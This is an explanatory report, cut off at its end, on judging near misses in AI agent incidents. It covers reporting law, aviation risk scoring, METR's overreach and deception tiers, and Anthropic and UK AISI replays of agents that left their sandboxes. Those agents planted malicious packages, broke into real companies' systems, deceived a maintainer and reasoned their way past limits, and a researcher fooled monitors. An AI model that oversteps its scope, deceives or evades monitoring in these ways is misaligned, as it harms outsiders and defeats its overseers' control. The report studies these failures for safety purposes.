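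Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, distinguish three kinds of cause in incidents with AI agents: the design and training of the system, the circumstances in which it acts, and errors the agent makes in perceiving, understanding, deciding or acting. If a malicious web page causes an agent to send private data to a stranger, the page is part of the circumstances, and poor screening of the agent's inputs is a fault in the system. A precursor analyst needs such distinctions to tell which barriers failed and which were never tested.

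Ezell and colleagues also specify the evidence investigators would need, including logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. Without such material, an outside analyst often cannot tell whether a safeguard blocked the agent or the agent dropped the approach on its own.

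*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system that partly avoids the need for agreed accident sequences. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. Ortega modelled parts of the proposal on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

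For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training to find and exploit a software flaw. If an amateur then did so with the model's help, the event would still be an incident even if the software's owner happened to fix the flaw before anyone was harmed. This is a considerable advantage over rules that apply only after harm occurs. But the regime would miss a danger that no claim in the argument covers, much as an event tree omits a failure that nobody imagined. A developer could also reduce its reporting duties by making vaguer claims. And an agency that knows an event weakened a claim still does not know how close the event came to a disaster.

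Current law covers few precursors. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses. California's SB 53 is somewhat broader. It also covers a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Neither definition would obviously cover a monitor that someone left switched off for ten days without an incident.

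Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI, although mature high-risk industries have such systems. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. People are more likely to notice an event that disrupts their work than one that a last barrier stopped without disruption, so a collection that relies on people's reports will probably miss many precursors.

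Even with good reports, analysts would have to agree on how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures of the same kind are one incident or many. The choice could greatly change a pooled estimate. In the AISI incident, for example, a single agent took most of the 19 unsanctioned actions, so scoring each action separately would count much of the same danger several times. If analysts instead treated the whole exercise as one event, they would lose the information that agents from two developers had misbehaved.

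## Scoring an event by the harm it could have done

An organisation that lacks the failure rates for a precursor analysis can still estimate roughly how serious a narrow escape was. It has to separate realised severity, the harm the event caused, from counterfactual severity, the harm it could credibly have caused if luck had been worse or the remaining barriers had failed. When a spanner falls from a scaffold and lands a metre from a worker, the realised severity is zero, but the counterfactual severity is a death.

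### Event Risk Classification

Airline safety staff have to decide which reports to investigate first, though most of them describe flights that landed safely. The Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) working group, made up of aviation safety professionals, developed Event Risk Classification for this purpose in the late 2000s. The UN's civil aviation agency explains the method in ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024). A scorer answers two questions about an event that has already happened:

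- If the event had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible accident have been?
- How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident?

The first answer picks a row of the matrix below, and the second picks a column.

| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Barriers limited | Barriers minimal | Barriers not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft or several deaths | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
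| Major: one or two deaths, or several serious injuries | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident. The scores rise steeply so that a few dangerous events stand out from hundreds of trivial ones. Organisations can adjust both the scores and the green, yellow and red bands that mark how tolerable each score is.

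Suppose a controller clears an airliner to take off in fog while another aircraft is still crossing the runway. The pilot sees it and brakes in time, so nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. The most credible accident is a collision that kills many people, so the event belongs in the top row. Little besides the pilot's eyesight was left to prevent it, so a scorer might call the barriers minimal and give the event 502. On a clear day, with a working runway alarm, the scorer might call the barriers limited and give it 102. A catering truck that dents the door of a parked aircraft would get 100, because minor damage was the most credible accident and nothing prevented it. The truck event gets the lowest of the three scores, although it is the only one that caused damage.

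According to ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, the method covers only the remaining barriers, not the probability of the event itself, so the scorer does not have to estimate how often aircraft cross an occupied runway. The answer to the second question is therefore a rough expert estimate of the conditional accident probability.

Airlines can also add up the scores to track how much risk they ran over a year. The total is easy to misread because a single judgment can dominate it, with one event scored at 2,500 counting as much as 25 dented doors. The total also rises if staff become more willing to report events, even when the risk hasn't changed.

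Other industries use similar scores. *Event Risk Scoring*, by the Norwegian risk management company DNV, describes organisations that place events on an ordinary risk matrix, which DNV considers flawed but useful for learning from incidents. In an alternative approach, the scorer imagines a reasonably foreseeable way for the event to become an accident, then judges how close it came by looking at the barriers that had not failed. If staff rate the falling spanner only by the injury it could have caused, it scores the same whether it falls into a fenced-off area or onto a busy walkway. If they also consider the barriers, the fall into the fenced-off area is much less serious.

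### METR's scores for AI agents

METR used a different counterfactual for its catalogue of 44 incidents with AI agents. It scored them by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, rather than by the accident that might have followed.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines two axes for each incident, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries the user intended, such as by breaking out of a sandbox or using an exploit to reach the internet. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user or choosing a method because it was less likely to be detected.

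METR divides each axis into four tiers. The lowest is for agents that stayed within the bounds of the task. Agents that subverted routine security or monitoring rank higher, and the top tier is for agents that resist an active human investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier. For overreach, it considered how hard the same feat would have been for a person, and for deception, how hard it would have been to detect reliably. Seven of the incidents come from that model's own system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), so the grader may have been biased.

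Suppose an agent has to repair a program but lacks access to one server. It finds a colleague's password in an old file, uses it to log in, and reports that it already had access. The repair works and nobody loses any data. The event scores zero on a scale of realised harm, but METR's method would count both the login and the lie.

The method also leaves out some things that an aviation scorer would count. An agent that escapes a sandbox to cheat on a maths test can get a high overreach score even if little was at stake. An agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes a hospital's records might get a low score, because only knowing overreach counts. METR's scores are therefore better evidence of what agents are willing and able to do than of how close anyone came to harm.

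The 44 incidents came from three sources:

- Eighteen came from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it. METR had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and picked the most interesting after a quick review.
- Twenty-four came from public documents that an AI agent had searched. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them and an OpenAI blog post the other three.
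- Companies shared two anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

METR collected the incidents to judge whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It marked the incidents whose severity approached what a minimal rogue deployment would require. The agents' observed abilities appeared to fall well short of what they would need to make such a deployment withstand a determined effort to shut it down.

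None of these numbers is a rate. METR chose its own cases for their interest, so 25 in 44 doesn't mean that agents deceive people in 57% of incidents. Anthropic's large share of the public cases doesn't show that its models behave worse, since a company that publishes detailed accounts of misconduct will supply more cases than one that publishes none. METR also found some public accounts hard to grade because they contained so little information.

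The worst incidents may be missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could have left the project silently at any point before approving the release of their information. They could also redact or anonymise what they had shared. METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report itself.

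The scores also depend on what counts as routine monitoring, which METR thought could have caught all 44 incidents. But a METR researcher working inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. An incident in a low tier could still be dangerous at a company whose monitoring is weaker than the level assumed for that tier.

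### Scales of realised harm

If a severity scale measures only the harm that occurred, most recorded events get similar ratings. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, drawn from a database of press reports, and weighted each by its severity rating.

| Rating | Weight | Incidents | Share |
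|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 44% |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 52% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 4% |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0% |

With 96% of the incidents in the bottom two categories, Abraham and colleagues acknowledged that the ratings could do little to separate them.

This is weaker evidence against realised-harm scales than it looks, because the ratings came from a field meant for national security impact. Two well-known fatal crashes, one with a Tesla in 2016 and one with an Uber test car in 2018, were rated "minor", while a complaint that Tesla had misrepresented its software was rated either "substantial" or "severe". Moving both crashes from "minor" to "severe" would raise the total weighted score from 180 to 274. Abraham and colleagues recommend established injury scales such as KABCO, which runs from property damage to death.

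A proper injury scale would correct the ratings of the fatal crashes. But running a red light at an empty crossing would still score zero for a driverless car, even if the same fault would kill someone at a busy crossing.

An incident with the AI platform Moltbook shows how far potential severity can exceed realised severity. Security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) rated the realised severity at 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, and the potential severity if someone had exploited the flaw at 4 to 5.

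Gomez and colleagues tested eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Their near-miss criterion flagged the Moltbook case, but only as an "alert", the middle of three outcomes. Severe cross-border harm would have led to "escalation". That difference is reasonable for an emergency service, because only people who were harmed need immediate help. It would be a poor basis for judging Moltbook's security, which was equally bad whoever found the database first.

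Realised-harm scales can also miss damage that accumulates. At the peak of one incident, users of the image generator Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues note that each image might rate only 2 or 3, but they rated the whole pattern 4 or 5. Even then, a scale that rated each type of harm separately could not combine several moderate harms into a severe one.

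### What the law makes developers report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of "incident" that includes events that could have caused harm but did not. Legislators have mostly required reports for a narrower set of events. The table compares the European Union's AI Act with California's SB 53, whose text comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

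| Law | Event that triggers a report | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| AI Act | Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Not always |
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Yes: death or bodily injury |
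| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | Yes |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| SB 53 | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No |

According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, amendments to the bill made stolen weights and loss of control reportable only if they result in death or injury. A criminal could therefore steal a frontier model's weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody had yet died or been injured as a result.

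The trigger for reporting deception requires a counterfactual judgment, because it applies only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A developer deciding whether to report must therefore estimate how much more likely such a disaster has become, and has an interest in a low estimate.

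The AISI incident of July 2026 would probably not have met any of SB 53's four triggers. The agent deceived a software maintainer and other outsiders rather than its developer, and AISI knows of no injury.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary. Since three of the four reporting triggers require harm, a summary with few incidents would be weak evidence that near misses were rare.

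The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act, adds deadlines and record-keeping. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises its commitment to send a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The reports cover "serious incidents", the term the Act also uses, but the recitals in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* recognise that companies must start keeping relevant information before one occurs, because it may otherwise be lost or overwritten. These records could preserve evidence of near misses that the company never has to report.

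Legislators have a reason to make actual harm the trigger for reporting, since it is far easier to establish that someone died than that someone could have died. An alternative is to list events that must be reported whether or not they cause harm, so that nobody has to judge what might have happened before deciding whether to report. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report any case of smallpox, however mild and whether or not it has spread. Gomez and colleagues propose similar automatic triggers for AI, including theft of a model's weights and loss of developer control.

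### Who decides what could have happened

Every counterfactual score depends on the accident the scorer imagines. ICAO states that Event Risk Classification was not designed for other industries, and that users first need a model of the barriers in their own field. Still, applying its matrix to the AISI incident can illustrate the problem. One scorer might imagine the malicious code damaging a few hobbyists' files, with limited barriers to prevent it, and give the event 4. Another might imagine it shutting down equipment in a hospital, with only luck to prevent it, and give the event 2,500. The second score is 625 times the first, although both scorers start from the same facts.

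Research would close some of that gap. The scorers could find out who uses the software, how quickly new code reaches those users and whether anyone else reviews it. They could also agree on a list of accidents before any incident occurs, so that neither a developer protecting its reputation nor a critic can choose one that suits their argument. If a wide gap remains, publishing both scores with their assumptions is more honest than averaging the scores.

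Scorers can interpret the word "credible" very broadly. ICAO distinguishes the most credible accident from the worst possible one, which keeps scorers from treating every flight delay as a potential crash. Aviation has long accident records to support that distinction, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. A scorer could require that each step in an imagined accident has either happened somewhere or worked in a realistic test. That rule would exclude much speculation, but it would also lead scorers to underrate new dangers.

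Scorers can also be too strict. Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Gomez and colleagues' criteria discarded the case before anyone assessed its severity, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The suspect already knew some toxicology, so AI may have made no difference. Even so, the lack of confirmation is a reason to keep a potentially grave case open until investigators know more.

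Trained scorers may also disagree. ICAO considers expert judgments about specific barriers far less subjective than ordinary risk ratings, but its guidance gives no figures on how often two experts choose the same box. A disagreement of one column can change a score by a factor of five. An organisation can easily measure how often scorers disagree by having two people score the same 50 events separately. If they agree on which five are worst, the scores are good enough for choosing what to investigate, even if the yearly total is unreliable.

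Outcome bias can affect how scorers answer the question about barriers. A scorer who knows that the maintainer refused the malicious code may conclude that human review is an effective barrier, even though the refusal is only one observation. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the same scorer might have called the review worthless. Caplan and colleagues found a similar shift when they changed only the severity of a patient's injury. Scorers could avoid this bias by rating the barriers from an account that stops just before the outcome.

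METR's overreach axis is less exposed to this problem because breaking out of a sandbox is the same act whatever happens afterward. Its deception axis is more exposed because everyone who grades an incident knows that somebody discovered it, which can make the deception seem easier to detect than it was.

High scores can also become less useful when too many events get them. Suppose a company records 1,000 events a year, 20 of which reveal a serious weakness, and cautious scorers mark 400 as potentially catastrophic. Even if the 400 include all 20, only one urgent investigation in 20 will find anything serious, and investigators may begin to skim. Rating the barriers as well as the potential harm helps, because a potential catastrophe behind effective barriers scores 50 instead of 2,500.

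An alarm does not help with harms that never stop, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on some users, because it would ring permanently. For these, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which monitor fraud losses and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. An AI company would first need to know the normal rate of each harm, but developers do not yet define or measure these harms in the same way.

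## Replaying an incident to see how much was luck

Anyone assessing a near miss has to imagine how else it could have ended. When the incident involves an AI model, investigators can partly observe those other endings by running the same model again from the same point. A model's weights don't change while it works, and its only record of a task is the text in its context, which includes its instructions, its earlier actions and the results from its tools. Investigators can therefore return the model to that point by restoring the text.

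A model run again from the same point in a recorded transcript may do something different, because it normally picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. The recorded outcome is therefore one of a range of possible outcomes. Resampling means running the model many times from that point to see how often each continuation occurs. Most accident investigators can't do anything like this. After the Columbia accident, NASA could fire foam at a spare wing panel, but it could not repeat the mission many times to see how often it ended the same way.

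### How resampling works

Suppose a company's agent is about to email a customer list to an outside address, then stops and asks for permission. Reviewers who want to know whether they can rely on this would take the following steps:

1. Choose a point in the transcript, such as the moment just before the agent asked.
2. Keep the text up to that point, or edit one thing in it, such as a line that marks the list as confidential.
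3. Run the model from there many times, with another program inventing the tool results so that no real email goes out.
4. Grade each continuation, usually with a second model, by whether the agent asked, sent the list or did something else.
5. Report the rate with its uncertainty. If the agent asks in 150 of 200 runs, the rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%.

Replaying the unedited text measures how lucky the outcome was, and replaying edited versions helps to find its cause. For example, if the agent asks in only 10% of runs after the confidentiality line is removed, it was mostly responding to that line rather than being careful with customer data in general.

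Resampling also helps with a selection problem. Reviewers tend to study a transcript because something striking happened in it. If 100 agents each have a 5% chance of stopping their own attack, about five will stop, and someone who reads only those five transcripts will think the model reliably restrains itself. Someone who reads only a transcript of a shocking attack can similarly overestimate how often the model would repeat it.

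### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

The best-documented replays come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. It covers four incidents in "capture the flag" exercises, all built by the same outside partner, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

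| Model | What it did | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database. | PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session later timed out while the model was preparing another. |
| Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. | The company's system stopped responding. |
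| Internal research model | Broke into systems of unrelated organisations after its own target shut down. | The model recognised a real company and stopped. |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, then broke into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. | The model used up its token budget. |

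Luck limited the harm in at least one of these cases. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to security firms, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them. Judged by how it ended, the incident with the internal research model is the most reassuring, because it is the only one in which the model itself called off the attack.

### The model that stopped

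The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5. It was working on its exercise as intended when the test environment shut down the target machine, which was set to run for only 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet, and spent about 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) testing and reasoning about whether that internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

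It then scanned the addresses around its old target and assumed the machines it found were other contestants' targets. It used passwords and access tokens to get into one system, downloaded files and inserted a script to control the system remotely. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

Anthropic tested whether the model had stopped because its safety training worked, if rather late, by resampling it from the point where it had stopped and letting each replay run for up to 10 actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays, though a reviewer could easily have credited safety training from the original run alone.

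So stopping at that moment was lucky. But the model would have had more opportunities to stop later, so its overall chance of stopping was higher than 5.5%. Suppose it would otherwise have carried on for another 120 actions, or 12 windows of 10. If each window brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of getting through all 12 without stopping would be 0.945¹², or about 51%, and the chance of stopping at some point would be about 49%.

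Even a 5.5% chance of stopping per window would be poor protection, because the model would take about 18 windows, or roughly 180 actions, to stop on average. Opus 4.7 needed fewer than 50 actions to get from discovering the real company to downloading all its users' email addresses.

The 49% also depends on the windows being independent, and they may not be. Suppose that in one run out of ten the model has some doubt about the simulation and a 55% chance of stopping in each window, while in the other nine it has no doubt and never stops. The rate in the first window is still 5.5%, but after 12 windows the model has stopped in only about 10% of runs. If the model only ever stops in the first window, the figure stays at 5.5% however long the run lasts. Anthropic raises both possibilities and does not know which is closer to the truth.

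Another of the company's experiments suggests that the decisions are correlated. Shortly before harmful actions in Mythos 5's transcript, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but it stopped in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier (a turn is one round of reasoning and action). The same pattern appeared in the incidents with Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. If a real company's name has a similar effect, the model is most likely to stop when it has just seen the name, and 49% is too high. New signs that the company was real could raise the chance again. Replays of 120 actions instead of 10 would measure this directly, though longer replays depend more on invented tool results.

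Sampling error adds further doubt. For example, if the 5.5% came from 11 stops in 200 replays, the 95% interval would be about 3% to 10%. The chance of stopping within 12 independent windows could then be from about 30% to 70%.

### What made the difference

Edited replays help explain why the internal research model stopped at all. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, the model never stopped. The researchers also tried prefills, where they wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning and let it continue. The stopping rate fell to 0% when they wrote that the internet was simulated and rose to 100% when they wrote that the situation was real.

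These results suggest that safety training taught the model not to attack real companies but did not make it good at admitting when it was attacking one. The 100% is somewhat inflated, because a model that has just "written" that a company is real may act accordingly simply to be consistent. A neutral prefill gave 14%, so the rate may also depend on changes that were not supposed to matter.

The model's mistake about the internet was much less of a fluke than its decision to stop. When researchers replayed the earlier period of debate, the model again concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was simulated. When they gave it a command for ending a task that had become impossible, and said there was no penalty for using it, the model abandoned the exercise within four turns of losing its target in every replay. That command might have been a more dependable safeguard than the model's judgment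 about what was real.

Mythos 5 reacted differently to evidence. Anthropic replayed five turns from two early points in its transcript and edited the tool results to make the internet look more real or more fake, for instance by adding certificate details. When the model was about to commit to the malicious package, evidence that the internet was real led it to note that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one replay, the model said that the site looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

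Only an explicit statement stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route. It never did so when a tool result included a statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

Telling Opus 4.7 that access was prohibited changed its behavior more than giving it further evidence that its target was real. It already accepted that the target was a real company, and it acted against that company in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

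The replays suggest a different remedy for each of the three models that attacked real systems: a way to quit for the internal research model, a notice about permission for Opus 4.7, and unmistakable, frequently repeated limits for Mythos 5. A reviewer who knew only about the attacks might recommend the same remedy for all three. None of the four exercises' instructions had specified which systems were in scope.

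### Trying other models

Investigators can also give the transcript to a newer model to see whether it would have done better. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 generally held back more often than the models involved in the incidents, but the results depended heavily on the transcript. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never from the point where the internal research model began attacking its neighbours. In replays from the point where the internal research model had recognised the company, Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14% of the time and Opus 5 never did.

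In such a test, the newer model is given a long record of another model's misconduct as if it were its own, though it might never have got into that position itself. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that start from the beginning, with another AI model acting as an automated auditor and simulating the outside world. Each exercise could be solved only by going outside its permitted scope. Over 150 runs, the company counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system.

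| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |

With 150 runs per model, the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 is well within sampling error, but Mythos 5 differs from both by more than sampling error would explain. So Mythos 5's conduct in the real incident was probably not just bad luck.

The percentages are little evidence about ordinary use, because the auditor actively tries to elicit misconduct and nobody knows how often real users set a model an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model had also said, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic accepts that an agent which correctly recognises a simulation is less worrying than one that invents a simulation as an excuse, and its auditor's messages may sometimes have revealed that the situation was simulated.

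Failing to reproduce an incident can be just as hard to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of Anthropic's production models attacked the platform in a simplified version of the incident, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The scenario could therefore produce the behaviour, which makes the production models' results more informative than they would be alone.

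### Replaying the AISI incident

On 23 October 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the July incident in which a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces the institute's work, and the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes the experiments in detail.

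On long tasks, software periodically replaces the older part of a model's context with a summary to free up room. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary for the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the tool results. Separately, they asked the model what it thought it was doing.

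With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. "Continuing" here includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%). This section was in a summary of past work, and the model might have obeyed it more reliably in the instructions, where people would normally put such an order.

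Once Mythos 5 had reached that point, it was therefore almost certain to go on, so the original attack was not due to bad luck at the last moment. The replays may even have misled the model slightly less than the real event did, because Järviniemi and colleagues removed words such as "persona" and "sim" from every version of the summary, including the one with no clarifications.

Other models besides Mythos 5 also attacked. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Opus 5.5 often continued in circumstances where, when asked, they said continuing would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

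When Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave bad reasons. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they had too little information about the training to check.

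They also ran 100 simulated scenarios with different targets. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for the other four models. When Mythos 5 did not attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5, which never attempted delivery, also mostly cited practical obstacles, so these may explain its perfect score more than restraint does. It could attack more often where attacking is easier.

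Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the main transcript and the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. Their agreement on Mythos 5 is slightly weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because the two teams shared and discussed their results.

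The disagreement matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safe in every replay. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues analysed for this, but newer Anthropic models raised it much more often, so the cause of the improvement remains unclear. In its September analysis, Anthropic found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation, which is some evidence that training helped. Researchers could start by comparing replays in which a newer model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

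### What a replay rate estimates

A replay rate estimates how often a particular model, given a particular context, takes a certain kind of action within a set number of steps. In a precursor analysis, this would be the failure rate of one barrier, the model's own restraint, given everything that had already gone wrong. The replay rate does not estimate how often the model gets into that situation or how often harm follows.

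Rates for the same model can therefore differ enormously. The results for Mythos 5 come from tests with different starting points and different definitions of misconduct:

| Test | Where the runs began | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's original exercise | The start of the challenge | Any unsanctioned action | 21% (9 of 43) |
| AISI's 100 scenarios | A summary of failed attempts | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |
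| Anthropic's simulated exercises | The start of an exercise with no permitted solution | Any severely harmful action | 82% |
| AISI's replays with 16 clarifications | Just before submitting malicious code | Continuing or preparing the attack | 100% (25 of 25) |

None of these figures is the model's "true" rate of misconduct. A company deciding whether to use Mythos 5 for routine programming would need a fifth figure, from ordinary programming tasks. Rankings carry over between tests somewhat better than rates do, since Mythos 5 ranked worst in both organisations' simulated exercises. But Mythos 5.1 scored 33% in Anthropic's exercises and 0.3% in AISI's scenarios, so someone who saw only one of those figures could badly misjudge how safe it was.

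A replay that starts partway through an incident keeps the model's earlier misconduct in context, which may encourage more misconduct. Such a replay can still help show what the model would have done next in that incident, but it could overestimate the chance of an attack in a fresh run. Investigators can replay from several points to see where the chance of an attack rises. If it is low at the start and high after the model's first lie, a safeguard that catches that lie would be especially valuable.

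Simulated tool results are another weakness. A real website might return an error that sends the model in a new direction, while a simulator tends to return something plausible. Järviniemi and colleagues explain that a model that notices the simulation can bias the results either way. It may attack more readily if it thinks its targets are fake, or behave better if it thinks someone is testing its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident. They still advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 made the same claim while attacking real people.

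Graders also make mistakes, and these matter most when the outcome is rare. Suppose a model stops in 5% of replays, and the grader misses one stop in ten and wrongly reports a stop in 3% of the other replays. The reported rate is then about 7.4%, and nearly two in five of the reported stops are false. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders and could not check all their outputs by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in single rates, since a grader that is equally lenient in both conditions distorts the comparison less. The fall from 5.5% to zero when the company's name was fictitious is such a comparison, but the 49% was calculated from a single rate, the 5.5%.

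## Which safeguard deserves the credit

Replays can show how often a model refrains from harmful actions, but other safeguards are usually in place too. When an attack fails, a developer has to work out which safeguards helped stop it before deciding which to keep, improve or drop.

Lawyers often establish causes with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. By the same test, a safeguard prevented a harm only if the harm would have happened without the safeguard. For example, a chatbot's developer might put one filter on users' requests and another on the model's answers. A user asks for malware, and the request filter blocks the message. Without that filter, the answer filter would have blocked the reply, so the request filter fails the test. The answer filter also fails, because the request filter stopped the attack on its own.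 Neither filter gets credit, although the user would have got the malware if both had been missing.

After a harmful event, the but-for test can also make it too easy to assign blame. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live. If either of these alone would have prevented the incidents, the absence of each passes the test, and a critic can blame whichever they like.

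### Dividing credit between two barriers

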